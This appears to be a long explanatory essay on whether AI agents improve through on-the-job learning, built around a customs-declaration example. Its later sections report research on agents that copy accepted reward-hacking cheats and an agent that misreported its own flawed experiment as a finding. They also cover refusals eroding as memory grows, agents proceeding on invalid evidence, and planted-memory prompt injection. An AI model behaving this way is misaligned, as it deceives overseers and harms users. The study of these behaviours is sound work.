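The benchmarks don't yet provide a human comparison either. Snorkel AI, which helped develop *Continual Learning Bench*, is working on measuring how well people do on some of the benchmark's tasks. Until it publishes the results, we won't know whether a new employee given the same unfamiliar database would achieve a quarter of the possible improvement or nearly all of it.

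## From a higher average to reliable expertise

The gain metric compares averages, but an importer also needs to know how often the agent can work unsupervised. If an agent gets each declaration right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets $n$ in a row right with probability $p^n$. An agent that is right 90% of the time gets ten in a row right 35% of the time, and one that is right 99% of the time gets ten in a row right 90% of the time. The customs agent files about 100 declarations a week. At 99% accuracy, it would have only 37% of weeks without an error. To have an error-free week nine times out of ten, it would need 99.9% accuracy.

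In practice errors tend to cluster, which can make them easier to manage. Suppose the importer has ten suppliers that ship equally often. One agent has a 90% chance of success on every declaration. Another always succeeds with nine of the suppliers and always fails with the tenth. Both average 90%, but the importer would have to check everything the first agent filed. With the second, it can give the tenth supplier's shipments to the clerk and trust the agent with the rest.

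### The same task twenty times

Researchers can tell these two kinds of agent apart by running each task many times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) did this with 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. An agent passed a run only if the final records were correct and it had changed nothing else. Each task ran 20 times from the same starting state, so the agent could not learn from earlier runs.

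| Model | Average success on one run | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but an employer could rely on GPT-6 Astra for nearly half of the tasks and on Kimi K3 for fewer than a fifth. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but not reliably. Many failed runs ended normally after making valid changes to the records, with no sign of failure in the tool calls.

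Models can also become more accurate without becoming much more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. Newer models had moderately higher overall reliability scores than older ones on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, but hardly higher scores on GAIA, a test of general assistant work. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are older than Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

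The consistency measure may explain part of this result. An agent that succeeds on a task with frequency $p$ scores $(2p-1)^2$, so an agent that always fails gets the maximum score. If a new model raises success on a task from 10% to 90%, the consistency score stays at 0.64. The researchers found that small models were often as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Small models may also score well because they fail consistently.

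### Why repeated runs differ

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied why agents that operate a desktop computer are inconsistent. One agent, running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. Removing the randomness in how a model picks its next token, an obvious possible cause, made two small models more reliable and a third less reliable.

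Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share that GPT-5 solved in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and the share for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from ambiguity about what the user wanted, which a new employee would resolve by asking.

Their last experiment comes closest to learning on the job. They ran each clarified task several times, had a model compare the successful and failed runs, and gave the agent a plan based on the comparison. After two rounds, GPT-5 solved 65.1% of tasks in all three attempts, and Kimi 2.5 rose from 38.2% to 42.4% on the same measure. Claude fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and recovered only to 66.2% after the second, perhaps because the model that wrote the plans couldn't see all the changes Claude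 had made through code. Experience can thus make an agent more reliable at a task it repeats, but a poor plan can make an agent that was already doing well less reliable.

### Cases the agent has never seen

Repetition doesn't help with a kind of case that hasn't come up before. The importer can estimate how common such cases are from its own records, using a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If $N$ is the number of cases so far and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, then

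$$P(\text{next case is of a new kind})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}$$

Suppose that after 500 declarations the agent has met 80 kinds of case, 40 of them only once. The chance that the next declaration is of a new kind is about 40/500, or 8%. To see why, suppose that one of the 500, picked at random, had arrived last. It would have been of a new kind only if no other declaration was of the same kind, which is true of 40 of them. The chance is nearly the same for the next declaration.

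The estimate is rough because it is based on only 40 such kinds, and the true figure could easily be 6% or 10%. The estimate also depends on how finely the importer divides its cases into kinds, and it assumes that next month's shipments will be like last month's. A new tariff schedule or a batch of new suppliers would make the estimate too low.

How fast the figure falls depends on how many rare kinds there are. If a few dozen kinds cover nearly everything, the agent will soon have seen them all. With a long tail of rare kinds, the chance of a new one might fall only with the square root of the number of cases, so that halving it takes four times as much experience:

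| Declarations seen | Working days at 20 a day | Chance that the next is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 4% |
| 8,000 | 400 | 2% |
| 32,000 | 1,600 | 1% |

A single agent would take more than six years to reach the last row. Sixty-four copies, each working for a different importer, would together file 32,000 declarations in 25 days. But pooling their experience doesn't help with cases that only one importer has. If half of the unseen cases are local, like Supplier X's packing lists, pooling reduces the other half from 4% to 0.5% and leaves the local half at 4%. Each importer's agent would still meet a new kind of case 4.5% of the time.

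New cases matter only as far as the agent gets them wrong. Suppose it gets 99% of familiar kinds right but only 60% of new ones. The importer then has three ways to reduce the errors:

| Situation | Wrong declarations per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| After 500 declarations | 41 |
| After 32,000 declarations | 14 |
| After 500, with a stronger model that gets 90% of new kinds right | 17 |
| After 500, referring every new kind to the clerk | 9 |

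In these invented figures, a stronger model helps nearly as much as six years of experience. Asking the clerk for help works even better and takes fewer than two questions a day, but only if the agent can tell which cases are new to it.

### What human experts learn

Psychologists' best-known experiment on how people get from competence to expertise used chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good amateur about 8 and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that the master saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, as single units, and did not have a better memory in general. They thought recognising a chunk also brought a suitable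 move to mind.

An agent has the whole packing list in its context window, so it doesn't need chunks to remember it, but it does need to recognise what kind of case it has. In a 1981 study by Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser, novices sorted physics problems by surface features, such as whether they involved a slope, while experts sorted them by the principle needed to solve them. Agents make the novices' mistake when they merge notes on puzzles that only look alike. The customs skill avoids this because its description names the feature that matters, a single weight on the packing list. Writing that description required understanding the problem, and loading the skill only saves the agent from having to work it out again.

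Anders Ericsson argued that experience alone doesn't make an expert. In a 1993 study with Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer, he found that among violin students in Berlin, the best had practised alone for about 7,400 hours by age 18, compared with 5,300 for good students and 3,400 for future music teachers. He attributed the difference to deliberate practice, meaning repeated exercises that target a particular weakness, with feedback and usually a teacher's direction. Ordinary work seldom provides this, because people mostly repeat what they can already do.

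Ericsson's critics accept that practice matters but think he exaggerated how much. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies in 2014 and found that deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music and less than 1% in the professions. Ericsson objected that many of the studies counted practice that no teacher had designed. But when Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated his violin study in 2019, the good students had practised about as much as the best ones. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found that some chess players became masters after about 3,000 hours, while others needed more than 23,000.

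Practice aimed at weaknesses should be easier to arrange for an agent than for a person. The harness could collect the 40 kinds of declaration that have come up only once, along with everything the clerk corrected, and have the agent redo each one twenty times overnight from a fresh context. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did something similar by writing plans only for tasks that their agent sometimes failed. Their mixed results, like the violinists', suggest that the same practice helps some learners much more than others. The researchers also knew which runs had succeeded, whereas the importer has checked answers for only some of its declarations.

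### Knowing when to stop or ask

Kahneman and Klein repeat the saying that true experts know when they don't know. Agents are poor at acting on the limits of their knowledge even when they recognise them. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models tasks based on factory quality control, in which each analysis depends on an earlier check. For example, if a gauge is too imprecise, there is no point analysing why the parts it measured differ. The data came in matching versions, so that the same check passed in one and failed in the other.

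The agents correctly continued 92% of the time when the check passed, but correctly stopped or changed course only 19% of the time when it failed. In 174 cases, an agent reported the correct result of the check and then ran the analysis that result ruled out. The scoring is strict, because running the analysis counts as an error even if the agent disregards it in the report. Quality-control experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of such cases, which is still far too often for unsupervised work. A customs agent with this habit would calculate that packaging made up a third of the shipment's weight and still file the declaration.

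Telling the agents they were allowed to stop greatly changed how some of them behaved. The top-ranked model's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% when it should have stopped, but fell from 82% to 67% when it should have continued. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 17% to 44% on stopping, with no loss of accuracy on continuing. The other models all stayed below 50%, so for most models a missing instruction does not fully explain the failure to stop.

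An agent could use its confidence to decide when to ask, but only if its confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong. An agent that is 90% confident about every declaration and right about 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help it choose which ones the clerk should see. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. The models' ability to separate successes from failures had improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it.

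### How near agents are to a professional standard

How often agents succeed depends heavily on how good the work has to be. *EverydayBench* (2026) scored 1,463 runs by 19 combinations of model and harness on everyday digital work. With a passing score of 75%, 54% of the runs passed. Only 32% passed at 85%, and only 7% at 95%. The ranking of the agents changed much less than the pass rates, so a leaderboard can correctly identify the best agent but give little indication of whether any agent is good enough.

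*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI graded agents on its own work by the standard it sets for its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the grading criteria, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Agents did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1, for instance, produced a cluttered chart even when given many samples of Epoch's house style.

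In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, is more favourable. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with gaps that no longer come from simple errors. Both assessments can be right, because impressive work can still need a colleague to fix it.

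The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often human judges find the result at least as good as a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 16.1%, according to an update from the benchmark's makers reposted by Human Progress. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

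This sixteenfold rise in about a year came from new models and better harnesses, not from agents that had spent months with a client. It is strong evidence that professional skill can grow quickly without learning on the job, but weaker evidence about jobs that depend on local knowledge. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. A freelancer's written brief supplies much of what an employee would have to find out. Epoch's tasks leave more for the agent to find out, and agents had trouble there with the kind of learning from examples that a new colleague does in the first weeks.

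### Evidence from agents at work

Field evidence could show whether an agent gets better at its work over months with one organisation. The Gradient Flow newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* says that a deployed system is often no better on day 500 than on day one. It counts more than 20 startups trying to change that, but gives no measurements of the problem or of their progress.

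Individual accounts are hard to interpret because too much changes at once. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Pawel Jozefiak (2026) describes three big improvements within a year in the agent he built to work for him overnight. All three came with new models. With Fable 5, he noticed that the agent knew more, found the right item in a large context more often and left him less to fix. He had no copy of the agent without its stored experience to compare it with, so his account can't show how much that experience added. He was presumably also getting better at running the agent. Epoch also benefited from a newer model, and now partly automates a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets the chart right in one try.

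Cursor ran a better-controlled test of its live training on groups of users. But that training pools lessons from all of Cursor's customers, so the result doesn't show whether an agent gets better at one organisation's work.

An importer could run a stronger test by randomly assigning each declaration to its experienced agent or to a copy of the same model with an empty memory. If experience raised accuracy from 95% to 97%, the importer would need about 1,500 declarations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At twenty declarations a day, that would take about seven months, and the importer would have to keep the same model throughout. It could finish sooner by having both agents prepare every declaration and filing only one version, but someone would still have to determine the correct answer whenever the agents disagreed and check a sample of the cases where they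 agreed.

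## Checking an agent that keeps changing

An importer that tests its customs agent before deploying it learns how that version behaves. Once the agent saves its first note, the importer is using a different version that nobody has tested. The change may be tiny, but the model reads the note along with everything else in its context, so the note may also affect unrelated cases. After a month, the agent might have forty notes and three skills that didn't exist when the importer ran its tests.

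### Releasing one change at a time

Software firms face the same problem whenever they update a program, and Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, proposes treating agents in the same way. Suppose the customs agent wants to adopt the over-broad rule that all suppliers enter net weight as gross. A careful release would have six steps:

1. **Propose.** A model writes the new rule as a candidate and lists the errors it should fix. The working agent doesn't see it yet.
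2. **Replay.** The harness runs the candidate on past declarations with known answers, using a copy of the filing system so that it doesn't file anything twice.
3. **Compare.** The harness lists every declaration that the old version got right and the candidate gets wrong, and every one where the reverse happened.
4. **Release to a few.** If the comparison looks good, the candidate handles one declaration in ten, and the clerk checks those closely.
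5. **Monitor.** The importer tracks corrections, rejected declarations and how often the agent asks for help.
6. **Roll back.** If any of these gets worse, the harness restores the old version and somebody rechecks what the candidate filed.

The replay is hard to build because, as Feizi points out, a log records only one course of events. If the candidate opens a product sheet that the old version never opened, the copy of the system has to be able to supply it.

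The third step checks results case by case because an average score can hide serious damage. In one of Zhang's experiments, a candidate fixed 42 tool-use tasks but broke 28 that had worked before. The release process rejected it, even though it would have raised the total number of working tasks by 14.

Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, turn this into an exact rule for editing skills. They replay up to 36 past cases, half of which the agent had failed and half of which it had passed. They first rerun these cases with the current skills, because the skills may have changed since the agent first attempted them. Let $F_0$ be the number of old failures that now pass and $R_0$ the number of old passes that now fail. $F$ and $R$ are the same counts with the candidate edit. The harness accepts the edit only if

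$$(F-F_0)-(R-R_0)>0\quad\text{and}\quad R\le R_0$$

Suppose that with the customs agent's current skills, $F_0=2$ and $R_0=1$. The broad rule about suppliers gives $F=9$ and $R=4$, a net gain of 4, but it fails the second condition because it breaks three more declarations than the current skills do. A narrower rule with $F=6$ and $R=1$ has the same net gain and passes.

Moll and colleagues tested this on tasks with simulated hospital records, such as ordering medication. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved 40.6% of the tasks without skills and 88.8% with skills that had passed the check. When the harness applied every proposed edit unchecked, the model solved 63.5% with four proposals per batch and 40.1% with one. When the harness ran all the replays but ignored their results, the model solved 67–71%, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain. On a second set of hospital tasks, however,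 GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 did about as well without skills as with them.

Replaying cases protects only the abilities that the cases cover. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an update may damage untested abilities without anyone noticing. Replaying also takes a lot of computation, and Moll and colleagues needed 411 agent calls for each batch of 48 tasks. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) describes a check that needs less computation, in which a model reads the old and new versions of a skill and looks for useful rules that have disappeared and patches that fit only one case. This check might catch the supplier names missing from the broad rule, but it can't show how the agent will behave when it follows the new text.

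### What can be read and undone

The three kinds of lasting change differ in how well a person can check them and how cleanly the importer can reverse them.

| Change | How to inspect it | How to undo it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | Read it | Delete it or restore the old wording | Summaries and skills based on it may keep the error |
| Skill | Read the instructions and run any code on past cases | Restore the previous version | Other skills may depend on the new version |
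| Weights | Test the model's behaviour, since the numbers mean little to a reader | Reload the old weights or detach the adapter | Every other lesson from the same training run disappears too |

Good records make skills easier to reverse. Moll and colleagues store each skill with the type of failure that prompted it, the test score that justified it and the skill it replaced. A reviewer can then trace a strange decision to one document and withdraw that document.

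Agents often build other memories from their notes, so even notes, which look simplest to undo, can be hard to remove completely. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting the original record wasn't enough to remove its content from an agent's memory. The deletion also had to deal with the summaries the agent had derived from the record.

An agent's memory can also look safe to a reader and still cause harm. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), agents summarised toxic conversations, and a classifier rated the summaries as clean. Agents given these summaries still wrote more toxic replies than agents given summaries of neutral conversations. Screening the messages before the agents summarised them reduced the problem substantially.

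Restoring old weights is technically easy if the developer has kept a copy. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that retrains small models. When it added 17 training examples to fix the last two failures on a test of classifying requests, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%. The system then restored the earlier model instead of trying to correct the damage with more data.

### How many cases a check needs

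Small declines are expensive to detect. Suppose the old version gets 95% of declarations right and the importer wants to know if an update has lowered this to 93%. The importer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. The number of cases for each version is then

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

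where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.95 and 0.93, the formula gives $7.84\times0.1126/0.0004$, or about 2,200 cases per version. If the importer divided its live work between the two versions, it would need 4,400 declarations, which is 220 working days at twenty a day. It could check about one update a year.

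Running both versions on the same past declarations can require fewer cases, because the importer can ignore those that both versions get right or both get wrong. If the update breaks 3% of declarations and fixes 1%, about 780 declarations are enough. But an agent's results also vary between runs of the same version. If this variation raises the figures to 6% broken and 4% fixed, the importer again needs nearly 2,000 declarations, all with verified answers.

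The 36 cases that Moll and colleagues used can therefore detect only large problems. An edit that broke 2% of the tasks the agent used to get right would have about a 70% chance of breaking none of the 18 cases the agent had passed before.

Small losses can also add up. If each of ten updates lowers accuracy by half a point, detecting the first drop would take about 31,000 cases per version. Detecting the total drop, from 95% in the original to 90% in the tenth version, takes only about 430. The importer should therefore keep the original version and compare each new version with both the original and its immediate predecessor.

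A company with many customers collects cases much faster, which helps explain how Cursor can test and release a model every five hours. But even with a large sample, the company measures only what it has chosen to score, and Composer learned ways to raise its reward without doing better work.

### Refusals that fade as memory grows

An agent can get better at its job while becoming less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent do ordinary software repairs for three rounds and save strategies from them. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights stayed the same. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with the saved strategies in its context. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests before it had saved any strategies and 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

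Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and to decide for itself raised its refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

The decline can also be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, Shao and colleagues tested an agent on ten requests after every ten rounds of work. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much worse. According to the log, the agent had recently received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund and had concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. This was one run with few test requests, but it shows how an agent can turn a single misleading reward into a general policy. By contrast, safety declined gradually when models trained on tasks they had generated themselves.

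Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same kind of decline in all seven models they tested. The agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, yet GPT-4o then carried out 50% of a set of harmful web-browsing requests, up from 37%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 23%, up from 17%. The agents didn't recover in runs of up to 800 steps.

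When Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful requests, almost the same as with no memory, so longer prompts alone don't explain the effect. They attribute it to the content of the memories, which is mostly advice on how to finish a task, with little on when to refuse one. Adding records of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

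These models are older than the ones firms now use, so the size of the effect may have changed. Still, a customs agent with hundreds of notes on getting declarations accepted might be more likely to understate a shipment's value if asked. Replaying past declarations wouldn't reveal this, because none of them involved such a request. The importer would also need to test the agent, with its current memory loaded, on requests it should refuse.

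### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

Agents that share their work can pick up bad habits from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve honestly.

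Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In another, adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents may read the word "accepted" as permission, and that the code also shows them a method that works. A rejection withdraws the permission, but agents can still see the method. A memory store that keeps failed cases as warnings might also lead agents to copy them, though Vaid didn't test whether deleting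 the cheat from the record would stop the copying.

The habit carried over to new problems within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The smaller gap is mildly encouraging for systems that pass on short notes, but Vaid leaves open whether a cheat in a shared memory or a training set would have lasting effects.

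Whether agents cheat also depends on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another.

The danger for the importer is an automatic check that agents can pass dishonestly. Suppose one copy of the agent understates the gross weight on a declaration so that packaging makes up less than a fifth of it, and the filing system accepts the form. If the harness saves accepted declarations as examples, other copies may do the same. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed tests the agents can't see.

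### Planted memories

Someone may also put a bad lesson into an agent's memory on purpose. Agents read emails, web pages and documents from outside the firm, and these can contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction. If the agent has no lasting memory, its effect usually ends with the session. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) points out that memory files make agents more useful but also allow such text to persist.

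This makes the attack harder to detect, because the session that stores the text may look normal and the harm comes later, during an unrelated task. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that even agents that resisted manipulation within a single interaction were still vulnerable when the content persisted. Reusable skills were more vulnerable overall than memories or the session's context.

An importer can limit the risk by recording where each lesson came from and requiring a person to approve any lasting instruction based on an outside document. If it later discovers a planted memory, it can use those records to identify which other notes and skills to withdraw.

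### When one customer's lesson reaches another

A company that runs customs agents for many importers would like its agents to learn from each other. But even the short note on Supplier X reveals who supplies the importer, and a fuller record might include prices. Wang, He and colleagues showed in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* that outsiders could get agents to disclose private records stored in their memory.

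An agent can disclose one user's information to another even without an attacker. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that search one pooled memory for all users and so sometimes return another user's entries. A shared lesson can also be wrong for the person who receives it, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call unintentional contamination in *No Attacker Needed*. For example, an agent might learn to round every weight to a whole kilogram for one importer, then do the same for another who needs decimals.

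Separate memories prevent most of this, but each agent then has to learn common procedures for itself. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this repeated learning by testing a system that shares procedures but keeps each user's preferences private. Before a lesson is shared, a model replaces the user's specific values with a reminder to look up the current user's own. On web-browsing tasks, agents that shared lessons this way chose the right step 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points more often than agents with separate memories.

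The benefit of sharing depended on what the user's own agent already knew. With one model, sharing added 4.1 points when the agent had no experience of the website, 1.3 points when its own memory covered about half of the tasks' websites, and nothing when it covered nearly all of them. New customers therefore lose the most from separation, while an importer whose agent has handled the same suppliers for a year may lose almost nothing.

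Filtering also doesn't seem to hurt performance compared with sharing everything. When Hu and colleagues let agents see other users' preferences as well, average success was lower than with filtered sharing for all four models they tested. The agents sometimes applied another user's preferences even though these were labeled by user and the agents had been instructed not to. The tests measured task success, so they don't show how much private information might get through the filter.

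The customs skill for packing lists with only one weight would pass such a filter unchanged, because it doesn't name any suppliers.

### Whether slow updates keep the benefit

One reply to all these problems is that agents can change slowly and visibly. If they learn through written notes and skills, and a person or a test approves each change, they may keep most of the benefit of learning with much less risk.

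Zhang's experiment on web-browsing tasks supports this. The original agent succeeded 17.0% of the time. After a series of updates, it reached 34.2% when every candidate had to pass the case-by-case comparison and 35.0% when none had to. The 0.8-point difference is probably noise, since Zhang also reports 35.5% for the version with checks. The checks rejected 42% of the candidates, and the accepted updates broke 18 tasks that had worked before, compared with 95 without checks. In Moll and colleagues' experiment, learning was worthwhile only when the edits were checked.

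But these results come from tasks that a program can score. Moll and colleagues' method added only 0.9 points, which is within the noise, on tasks where an agent could act in many ways and the results were harder to check, such as operating a computer through typed commands. Neither experiment tested whether the agents still refused harmful requests. The reply also doesn't apply to tacit skills that only training can teach, because nobody can read a weight update before approving it.

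Waiting also means that the clerk has to keep correcting the same error until somebody approves the change. The importer could shorten the wait for changes that could do little damage. The agent could use a note about one supplier immediately, because the clerk can read it in seconds and an error would affect only that supplier's shipments. A rule for all suppliers would wait for a replay of past cases, and a change to the weights would also need tests of unrelated abilities and refusals. Neither Zhang nor Moll and colleagues tried such a schedule, so we don't know how much learning it would preserve over months of work.
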